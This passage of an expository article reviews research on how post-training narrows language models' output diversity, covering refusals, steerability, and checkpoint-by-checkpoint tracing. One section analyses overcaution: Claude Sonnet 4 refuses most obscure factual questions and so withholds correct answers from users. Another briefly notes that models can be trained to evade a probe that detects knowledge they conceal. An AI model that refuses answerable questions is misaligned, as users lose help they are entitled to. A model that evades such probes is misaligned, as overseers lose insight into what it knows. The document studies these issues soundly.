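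The study compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. The preference-tuned models (DPO and reinforcement learning) were less varied on a standard measure of distance between programs, but they had higher effective semantic diversity than both the base and the supervised models. Their advantage over the supervised models came mainly from reinforcement learning, since the gain from DPO alone could have been due to chance.

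When Shypula and colleagues looked at valid programs alone, the order changed again: preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than supervised ones. The two results are compatible. Suppose that, out of 32 programs each, a supervised model writes 8 valid ones, all different, and a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid ones, consisting of 12 different programs written twice each. Effective semantic diversity is 0.25 for the supervised model and 0.38 for the preference-tuned one. But 8 valid programs drawn at random from the preference-tuned model's 24 would include an average of 6.8 different ones, compared with the supervised model's 8.

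Effective semantic diversity matters to a user who wants as many working programs as possible. But to tell whether training narrowed the range of good answers, an assessor needs to compare diversity among only the valid programs, because a large enough gain in reliability can keep effective semantic diversity from falling even when valid programs have become much less varied.

The study also used 100 creative writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity. The score for each pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity. The appendix gives scores for three styles of prompt. The averages across those styles for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the Tulu 3 models built on it are as follows.

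| Training stage | Quality | Dissimilarity, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 19 |

The base model falls from first place to last once the score includes quality. The other three tie, although the paper's statistical tests show preference-tuned models well ahead of supervised ones in creative writing. The appendix results don't support that lead, since DPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning in only one of the four model sizes and generations. The tie depends on the formula counting quality twice. If it counted quality once, the supervised model would score roughly 33 and the reinforcement-learning model 25.

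In the programming results, any program that runs counts as valid, even one that returns zero for every input. Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version of the score, which treats a valid and an invalid program as different. They applied it to sets that contained only valid programs, where this rule has no effect. In an unfiltered set, sixteen identical valid programs and sixteen programs that crash would score 0.52, the same as 32 valid programs split evenly between two meanings.

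### Refusals that look like lost knowledge

A model's caution can look like a loss of ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of 201 models from their answers to factual questions, on the principle that a model needs room to store each fact. The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to rivers and researchers that few people have heard of. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li averaged the scores of the seven tiers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%.

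| Tier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: correct | Wrong | Claude Sonnet 4: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 85% | 0% |
| 4 | 87% | 9% | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 15% | 1% |
| 6 | 37% | 19% | 2% | 3% |
| 7 | 11% | 22% | 2% | 6% |

Refusals make up most of the rest. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The older 3.7 Sonnet was right far more often than wrong on that tier, although Li describes it as "bluffing instead". Sonnet 4's extra refusals therefore withheld many correct answers from users and prevented few errors.

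Refusal is the likely cause of much of the gap, judging by results with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Sonnet 4's score on the fifth tier rose from 15% to 34%. Li chose questions that can't be worked out by reasoning, so the model had presumably stored some of the facts it failed to give when reasoning was off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the same tier fell from 77% to 48%, and its errors fell from 8% to 2%. Li attributes such drops largely to greater caution, so caution can apparently lower a score by 29 points without any loss of knowledge. With reasoning on for both models, the overall gap shrinks from 21.5 points to 4.2.

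Sonnet 4 may still have the rest of the facts stored, but Li writes that the older model's answers "make it plausible but do not prove it". Those answers are evidence of what 3.7 Sonnet had stored, and Sonnet 4 may have been trained on different data or have less room for facts. A model that had lost a fact and could detect the loss would also refuse. Li's claim elsewhere in the paper that the gap is an artefact of refusal policy therefore goes further than the data allow. Settling the question requires tests that prompt for the missing answer in other ways.

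The wording of the questions may also have encouraged refusals. Half of the original fifth-tier questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one work or colleague, and they instruct the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. A new version of the model that followed this instruction more strictly would refuse more often, even if its knowledge and its developer's refusal policy had stayed the same.

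Technical faults can also look like refusals. Benjamin and Lawrence checked the first version of the test in a 2026 forum post and found that the software turned some failed requests into empty answers, which the grader counted as refusals. When Lawrence ran out of credit partway through a run, GPT-4o mini appeared to refuse everything from the fourth tier onwards. Such a simple fault probably doesn't explain Sonnet 4's gradual decline, but an assessor should always read a sample of the raw refusals.

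The scoring rule also affects which models count as equally able. Li gives refusals and wrong answers the same score, zero. If each wrong answer instead loses two points, the estimated size of the cautious Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while that of GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. An assessor who matches two versions on a single score should check that the match still holds when wrong answers are penalized.

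### Where matching fails

Matching on accuracy would exclude most of the fifth-tier questions from a comparison of the two Sonnets, because one model answers them and the other doesn't. These questions cover rare facts in the tail, where losses are hardest to notice. An assessor should therefore report how many items the matching removed and of what kind, and treat them as unresolved, because finding no narrowing in the matched items doesn't show that there was none in the excluded ones.

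Poems, metaphors and gift ideas have no right answer, so models can't be matched on accuracy. Someone has to decide which answers are good enough to count, and the result can depend on the threshold they choose. Requiring only that a story be coherent and follow the prompt removes the failures and leaves most of the range intact, but a stricter threshold may remove unusual stories along with bad ones. It is safest to repeat the comparison at several thresholds and distrust a conclusion that holds at only one.

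Judges may also prefer the new version's usual style. If a judge rejects every story that departs from it, the old version's remaining stories will be as uniform as the new version's, and the comparison will miss a real loss of variety. Benjamin and Lawrence suspected this kind of bias in Li's test, where answers to the researcher questions earned full marks only if they cited evidence. Claude models earned full marks about 16 percentage points more often than the median across developers, perhaps because they tend to cite evidence at length. Using human judges doesn't fully solve the problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that human raters favor familiar text. But the bias is easier to detect when judges apply a short written standard and don't know which version wrote each answer.

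The comparison is hardest when the quality standard includes the policy being tested. Suppose the old version answers a question about a contested referendum ten times, giving four balanced overviews, three arguments for and three against. The new version gives ten balanced overviews. If "acceptable" means accurate and on topic, all twenty answers pass, and the effective number of positions falls from about 3 to 1. If it also means not taking sides, only four of the old version's answers pass, while all ten of the new version's still do, and the effective number is 1 for both.

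Filtering twice is therefore useful, once with a standard that leaves out the policy and once with a standard that includes it. In the referendum example, the narrowing disappears when the standard includes the policy, so the policy can account for all of it. A loss of variety in metaphors for time would show up under both standards.

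## Testing whether the missing answers can still be produced

A comparison at equal ability can show that a new version no longer gives some good answers by default, but a user may still be able to get them by asking. If the old version argued for a proposal in a third of its answers and the new one never does, the user can ask the new one to argue for it. The answer was suppressed if it returns on request, and lost if it doesn't return without retraining.

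Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, similarly distinguishes concealed knowledge from erased knowledge. Knowledge is concealed if some input can bring it back without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and erased if no input can. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can make a model relearn some erased knowledge. Since nobody can try every input, a finding that knowledge is erased is always provisional.

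### Asking, recognising and describing

Suppose nearly all of a model's metaphors for time now compare it to a river. An assessor can test whether the model can still produce other metaphors by making three ordinary requests, roughly in order of difficulty.

- Produce: give a metaphor for time that has nothing to do with water.
- Recognise: say which of two metaphors, a river and a loom, comes from a craft.
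- Describe: list the images that writers use for time, and estimate how common each one is.

A model that passes all three tests has probably changed only its default answer. If it lists weaving among the possible images but produces only water images, it can still describe the range of answers but has lost access to part of it.

The request should give away as little of the answer as possible. Almost any model can write a metaphor about a loom if the prompt mentions a loom. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether models stay careful about cause and effect when they give practical advice. GPT 5.5 was careful enough in 8 of 60 first answers, and in all 60 after a short prompt to correct itself. That prompt didn't mention confounders, reverse causation or selection bias, so it didn't supply the missing caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered in 40 of the 56 cases where its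 first answer had fallen short, so the result of such a test is a rate, not just a pass or fail.

An assessor who uses only one phrasing of a question could mistake a suppressed range of answers for a lost one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave four small models five open-ended survey tasks. Paraphrasing the question from call to call raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces, punctuation and similar details raised it by 0.01. A small sample can also easily miss a rare answer.

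The old version needs to be tested on the same requests. If it also fails them, nothing has been lost between the two versions, however poor the new one's results are.

### What one-sided training does to each ability

Dierking and colleagues studied how these abilities change during training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite poles of one of six cultural values, including individualism against collectivism and indulgence against restraint. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making twelve runs. They held out every question about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

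A neutral prompt measured the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to answer accordingly, even against its own inclination. A recognition prompt used nearly the same words but asked which answer expressed the pole. A question counted as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model got it right for both poles. The results below are for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs.

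| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After added recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The models' default answers changed before the models lost the ability to follow both poles. Early in the first of three passes through the training data, they already chose the trained pole on nearly all test questions. Llama 3.1 could still follow both poles on 27% of the questions after 48 updates, but on only 0.7% after 1,314. The losses were just as large on work and family questions.

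You can't tell how much steerability a model has lost by testing only its default answers. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default answers collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest.

With RLHF, steerability fell even where the model's default had hardly changed. At a $\beta$ of 10, Llama 3.1 chose the trained pole only 57% of the time, but when it answered steering requests in its own words, its agreement with the requested pole fell from 6.28 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Part of this drop may be due to general damage to the model, since a judge model rejected about 31% of the written answers at this setting as malformed.

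#### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition prompt to find out why steering failed. They call it a "won't" failure when the model recognises the right answer for each pole but doesn't give it when told to, and a "can't" failure when it fails at both tasks. Most were "can't" failures, and only a small share were refusals to follow the instruction.

The trained Llama models may instead have failed the recognition questions because they kept picking the trained answer, not because they had forgotten what the opposite pole was. They recognised both poles on 11% of the questions, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing separately for each pole. A model that always picked the trained answer, whatever the prompt asked, would recognise both on none.

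Their written answers support this explanation. After 1,314 updates, the models picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever pole the prompt requested. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the opposite pole, the answers still leaned towards that pole, averaging 4.89. This is well below the original 6.28, so there was a real loss, but the multiple-choice test made it look nearly total. An assessor should test for a missing view the way users would ask for it.

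#### Bringing steerability back

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, for both poles. A small number of updates raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%. The default stayed on the trained pole in ten of the twelve runs, but the share of default answers on that pole fell to 74% and 35% in the other two. A developer may therefore be able to keep the default it wants and still give users access to the alternatives.

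The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The researchers point out that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. Recognition also ended 18 points above its level before any training, so the added questions must have taught the models something about the task beyond restoring what they had lost.

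In a smaller experiment, Dierking and colleagues repeated the training on American survey questions, using the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The original model could follow both groups' positions on many questions where it failed to recognise them. Recognising a view is therefore not always easier than expressing it, so a model's failure to recognise a view is weak evidence that it can't express it.

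Dierking and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and they don't claim that their results describe released models, whose training combines many aims. The results do show that training towards one side can remove more than just the default.

### A fall that one instruction reversed

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found a similar change of default in released models. They tested how models respond to people in distress, using three-turn conversations with a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation on nine qualities, including restraint in giving advice, which means listening when the user hasn't asked for a solution.

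Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for restraint fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale. None of the study's other 25 pairs of successive models showed a fall of more than half a point. A developer watching only the average of the nine scores would have missed the change, because the average fell by only 0.32. The average fell so little partly because each score counts for only a ninth of it and partly because GPT-5 had improved on other qualities.

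The researchers then repeated the conversations with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points from the same instruction, which could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the behaviour was suppressed in GPT-5 rather than lost.

The size of the recovery depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 measured a gain of 1.67 points and GLM-5 a gain of 1.50, less than half of Claude's figure. Both gains are clearly above zero, so the instruction worked, but only one judge's scores support the claim of a full recovery. No human raters applied the study's scoring rules.

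The instruction may also partly explain GPT-5's restraint. Huang and colleagues describe restraint as knowing when not to give advice, and the prompt specified when. The result shows that GPT-5 can hold back, but not that it can still tell without instruction which users want to be heard and which want help. A better test would use a prompt with less guidance and include some users who do want advice.

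Huang and colleagues call the suppression "training-induced", but they explicitly present their proposed cause, too much optimisation for helpfulness, as a hypothesis. They had no access to OpenAI's training. The recovery also doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to offer more solutions. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points, which could be a deliberate correction or a by-product of other changes.

### Describing a range without producing it

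Jang and colleagues found that models can describe a distribution much more accurately than they sample from it. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the described distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.03 from the target. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, gave distances between 0.43 and 0.52.

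The 0.03 result is weak evidence because the prompt contained the target, so the model needed to do little more than copy it. A test on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys is more informative. The average distance from real respondents' answers was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as one simulated person at a time, and 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked it directly for the population's distribution. The model had no survey results to copy in this test, so it must have learned something about the spread of opinion that its separate answers didn't reflect.

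A policy is an unlikely cause here, as with other failures to produce random numbers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. Jang and colleagues compared three model families, and in all three the versions trained to follow instructions were on average further from the target distributions than their base models.

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o chose 37 in 52% of calls. Excluding the dominant answer can thus simply replace it with another. Similarly, if a model that has stopped comparing time to a river now calls it a thief in nearly every reply, other answers can still appear, but the range has not recovered. The assessor should therefore measure the effective number of answers both before and after the instruction.

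Stated distributions can be wrong too. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on six kinds of probability distribution. For five of the six, it named the distribution and its parameters correctly in 90% to 100% of cases, but its samples were far from the targets. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The probabilities it wrote out when asked were about as wrong as its samples, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target.

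The difference from GPT-4o's accurate descriptions may come from model size or the difficulty of the distributions. A model can name a distribution correctly without being able to give the probability of each outcome. An assessor should check a described range against survey data or the old version's measured answers before treating it as evidence of what a new version has kept.

Prompts and sampling settings did little to close the gap in the small model. The best fix without training was to choose a separate temperature for each target, which required knowing the right distribution in advance. This removed 19% of the error on five kinds of distribution not used in training. Arabi and colleagues also trained the model by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely, which removed 36% of the error on the same targets and lowered the coin's probability of heads to 4.1%.

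A model can therefore remain able to produce every answer but lose the ability to vary which one it gives. Someone who asks for a list of metaphors gets the whole range, while a thousand people who each ask for one get the same river metaphor. The other metaphors are suppressed, since a request brings them back. No ordinary request restores the variation across separate conversations, so that may be lost.

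### When the answer does not return

A model's failure to produce a missing answer on request is weaker evidence that the answer was lost than a success is that it was suppressed. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes nine-billion-parameter models that learned to reason before answering but stopped doing so after further fine-tuning. Making one model finish its reasoning before ending its reply recovered 43% of its lost performance after one kind of further training, but none after another. The second result suggested that the model had lost an ability, but a few training updates on worked solutions restored it to about the same extent in both cases, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

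By the definition used here, the ability was still lost after the second kind of training, because the prompts tried did not bring it back. "Lost" means that users can't get the ability through prompts, even if the model could regain it without relearning everything. This affects the choice of remedy, since a few updates take far less compute than a new training run on new data.

If the new version refuses to write the case for a proposal, the assessor can't tell whether it could have written it. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, so tests of its output alone can't settle whether it does. It is likewise unclear whether Claude Sonnet 4 knew the obscure facts it declined to give.

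The assessor should record such a case as blocked and not try to defeat the safeguard. Tricking the model into answering would reveal a weakness in the safeguard, but it wouldn't show what an ordinary user can obtain. The assessor can often ask a harmless recognition question instead. For example, a model that won't write a one-sided speech for a proposal may still identify which of two published speeches supports it. If it answers correctly, it can still tell the positions apart, although it may no longer be able to argue well for one of them.

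People with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. Dingeto's method gives a model a question with several possible answers and uses this activity to work out which answer the model represents as correct. When eight models were instructed to answer wrongly, the method still identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions whose answers the models hadn't learned.

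Dingeto then applied unlearning, a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, to the model gemma-2-9b. The rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. The test requires a set of candidate answers, and a model can be trained to evade it. It also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, so the assessor again needs the earlier version of the model for comparison.

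### What recoverability reveals about intent

Whether a missing answer returns on request doesn't show whether its loss was intended, because both intended and unintended changes can leave an answer recoverable or make it unrecoverable.

| | Returns on request | Does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Political opinions that a chatbot no longer volunteers | Hazardous knowledge that a developer removed by unlearning |
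| Unintended | Metaphors and random numbers crowded out by a favourite | Views that a model can no longer express after one-sided training |

After an unintended collapse, a model can often still produce the missing answers, which is why verbalized sampling works. The reweighting formula is the same for intended and unintended rewards, so it gives no reason to expect otherwise.

A model can fail to produce the missing answers because of its developer's deliberate choice. Unlearning is the clearest case, because the developer wants the knowledge to stay unavailable. But the loss may spread further than the developer intended. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, the same training run also lowered the model's recognition of answers in biology from 91% to 68% and in chemistry from 76% to 51%.

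A developer may train a model on one-sided preferences deliberately, to favour one value, or accidentally, by pooling ratings without noticing that most of its raters share that value. Dierking and colleagues simulated the accidental case by reversing a quarter of the preferences in their training data. With the weakest penalty, the model's default was on the majority's side 93% of the time, almost the same as when the preferences were unanimous (92%). An outsider could not tell from the model's behaviour whether the one-sided training was deliberate.

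The evidential value of a recovery can be put in numbers. If $I$ stands for an intended narrowing, $A$ for an accidental one and $R$ for recovery on request, then

$$\frac{P(I\mid R)}{P(A\mid R)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(R\mid I)}{P(R\mid A)}$$

Suppose the assessor initially thinks intended and accidental narrowing are equally likely, and that the missing answers return after 90% of intended narrowings and 80% of accidental ones. If the answers return, the probability of intent rises from 50% to 53%, and if they don't, it falls to 33%. The 90% and 80% are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates across many models. But unless the real rates are very different, the assessor can learn little about intent from the test.

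The test is much more useful alongside a written policy, because the policy implies what the result should be. Under OpenAI's default on contested subjects, the model should give opinions when asked for them. If the policy is a hard rule, the model should withhold the answer however the user asks, and getting the answer would mean that training had not fully implemented the rule.

The developer has no policy on river metaphors from which to predict the result. If the model often uses looms and glaciers again when users ask for something fresh, the developer knows that it doesn't have to reteach those images. It still doesn't know which part of training displaced them.

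## Tracing the narrowing to a training stage

A developer that saved copies of its model during training, called checkpoints, can look for the stage at which the model's answers narrowed. It asks each checkpoint the same questions with the same settings and sees where variety falls. Knowing the stage limits the possible causes, because developers add safety and style data at known points, and data can't affect a checkpoint saved before it was added.

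*Olmo 3* (2025) documents these points for a family of models released with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. The family has two main series. Think models reason step by step before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the share of prompts that came from safety datasets for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | Rules on style or content |
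|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | 5% | Filter against other developers' names and Chinese political values |
| DPO | 6% | 10% | Limit on how much longer preferred chat answers may be (Instruct only) |
| Reinforcement learning | None listed | None listed | A model scores chat answers for quality |

If Olmo 3's answers had narrowed only during reinforcement learning, the safety prompts could not have been the direct cause. If the answers narrowed at an earlier stage, the safety prompts could have caused it, but so could anything else that happened in that stage. The developers also trained candidates at several learning rates and chose between them partly through informal "vibe tests", and comparing checkpoints can't separate the effects of such choices from those of the data.

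The stage that appears to cause the narrowing can also depend on what one measures. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked variety through each step of a controlled training pipeline. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the variety of a model's next-token predictions differently from the variety of its finished answers.

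### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 15 tasks included mathematics, programming, news summaries, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. If $D_0$ is the average distance in meaning between the base model's answers and $D_s$ the distance after stage $s$, the loss at that stage is

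$$\frac{D_{s-1}-D_s}{D_0}$$

| Series | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, so the training method alone can't explain why their answers lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues point to differences in the data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the reasoning examples for Think, while the Instruct examples came from more sources.

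Instruct's supervised fine-tuning increased variety, although the table shows it as a 38% loss. The table compares the result with the base model, but this stage started from the Think model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised that by 24 points to 62%. DPO then cut it to 39%, and reinforcement learning to 34%.

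This gain is the study's best evidence that different data can restore variety, but the new examples may have added new answers rather than brought back the old ones. The explanation based on the number of sources is also less certain than it seems. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources for Instruct, but according to *Olmo 3*, the developers replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

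Both series ended with about a third of the base model's variety, but the losses were spread differently across the training stages. DPO may have reduced Think's variety only slightly because little was left by that stage. Inferring from the 4% loss that this kind of preference tuning is harmless would have been wrong for Instruct, and a developer that repaired only the supervised stage might see the loss reappear at the next.

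RL-Zero's 93% came with lower accuracy. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on one attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Variety also depended on the reward. A variant rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and variants rewarded for working code kept 88%. Reinforcement learning can also cause larger losses. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

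Safety scores help to narrow down why Instruct lost variety at DPO. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 on safety after supervised fine-tuning and 89.9 after DPO, so most of its safety behaviour was in place before DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety. Some of the largest losses at that stage were in news summaries, which give a model little reason to refuse. The length rule is a more plausible cause, although Karouzos and colleagues found that answer length didn't explain which models were more varied.

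They also checked whether the Think models' answers were alike only because the models reasoned first. Making the models skip the reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, and they report that variety did not recover on any task. Their own figures contradict this for one set of news articles, where the variety score of the final Think model's summaries rose from 0.091 to 0.220, close to the base model's 0.279. The quality of those summaries fell by nearly half, so much of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. On most other tasks the score hardly changed, which supports their conclusion that training had changed the model itself and not just the format of its answers.

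### Correct answers and contested questions

Part of the loss of diversity came from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used quality-filtered diversity to estimate how much of the loss remained among correct answers.

| Task | Share of the fall that persisted among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
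| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

By this measure, nearly all the narrowing on HumanEval was the loss of wrong programs, while most of the narrowing on IFEval was the loss of good answers. The HumanEval figure may understate the loss of variety among correct programs, because it relies on a general measure of meaning that can miss differences in how programs work. Think's correct programs had an average structural distance of 0.53 on HumanEval, compared with 0.89 for those of the base and RL-Zero models, but the 0.89 comes from a different set of problems, MBPP.

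Variety fell steeply on contested questions, which have no correct answers to filter by. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that people from 75 countries wrote to chatbots, many of them about values. It lost 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers also count TruthfulQA among their value questions.

A rule against taking sides could produce a loss of variety like the one on PRISM, but it wouldn't apply to the news summaries from another dataset, which lost 80% of theirs. A general narrowing that also reached contested questions is the simpler explanation, though such a rule could also have contributed to the loss on those questions.

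Supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct series restored 89% of the answer variety that Think's supervised fine-tuning had removed on TruthfulQA, but only 13% on PRISM. The new examples therefore did little to restore variety on questions about values.

Karouzos and colleagues warn that they "cannot determine which perspectives are lost". They measured distance between texts and did not classify the positions the texts took. A separate classifier detected more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers on PRISM. The model may still have expressed opposing views, or it may just have been incoherent. Instruct's answers contradicted each other less, which suggests that its positions had converged as well as its wording. To find out which views were lost, someone would have to label the position in each answer at each checkpoint.

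### How fine-tuning data sets a model's position

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saving checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to label each answer's position as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and it did so quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. That share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the share of neutral answers by only one point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

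Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat answers and was known for noncommittal replies. If so, a developer with no neutrality policy of its own can acquire another company's policy by training on answers from that company's model. A dataset labelled "chat" can then narrow a model's political answers as effectively as one labelled "safety". The change is policy narrowing for the company that set the policy, but an unplanned loss for the developer unless the developer also wanted it.

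Preference tuning usually changed positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset took nearly the same positions, though one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers differed in their values, preference tuning could reshape the model's positions. An assessor therefore can't rule out a training stage by its name and has to look at what the data at that stage rewarded.

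### Favourites already present in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West trace the problem further back in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, which compares checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models and two Tulu 3 models. The Tulu 3 models come from an open project that applied its own post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1. Each checkpoint answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times each.

| Model | Similarity after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
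|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Their conclusion that convergence was already strong after supervised fine-tuning fits the figures for Olmo better than those for Tulu. Before DPO, the smaller Tulu model still scored about 0.7, the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found typical of answers with different ideas. If the scores are comparable, most of that model's measurable convergence came later.

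The questions with the most uniform answers after one training stage were largely the same after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. We would expect this if the later stages made answers to all the questions more uniform. A policy aimed at narrowing answers on a few topics should instead move those topics up the ranking, so the ranking is worth comparing across stages for any model with saved checkpoints.

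The comparison has no score for the base models, which don't reliably answer questions, so it can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning removed. To test whether fine-tuning created the favourites or only revealed them, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught the format. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics. After training, the model still had clear favourites on most of the topics: rivers for time, photographs for nostalgia and shadows for doubt. The training examples contained none of these images, so the preferences must have come from pretraining.

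The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. Adding an example of the image that was already most common raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding an example of the sixth most common image left its share at 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all, and the images that had been most common mostly remained so.

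They conclude from this that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the sandwich example when it was repeated five to seven times. Those repeats made up less than 1% of a very small training set, and developers who want a new refusal or style normally supply thousands of examples. The experiment shows that a stray example is unlikely to create a new favourite answer, but it provides little evidence about what a deliberate policy can do.

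Finally, they tested three base models without training them further. The models produced fairly varied metaphors when given the opening of a sentence to complete. Adding a cheerful assistant's phrase, "Sure! Happy to help", made them converge. Llama then compared time to a river 87% of the time, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief 85% of the time.

How much a base model's answers converge depends on the prompt. Llama compared time to a river in 82% of its answers after seeing three well-known example metaphors, but in only 27% after seeing three less conventional ones. The most common metaphor can also change during training. The Olmo 3 base model most often compared time to a thief, but the published sample answers from its later stages all use a river. Pretraining seems to make several metaphors likely, and later training seems to help determine which becomes the most common.

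### Where the two accounts conflict

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse, while Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training mostly exposes what the base model already contained. Differences in measurement explain much of the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues used the base model's ordinary output, which is varied, as their baseline. Fortier and colleagues prompted the base model to behave like an assistant, and its output under that prompt is narrow. Both can be right if a base model can write in many ways and post-training makes one of the narrower ones the default.

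Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed 37% of the remaining distance between answers in the smaller Olmo Instruct series, while Fortier and colleagues found that it removed only 15%. The two groups also used different settings. The first sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and the second at 1.0, with different questions and embedding models. Either group's figure for a single stage is therefore a poor guide to what another assessor should expect.

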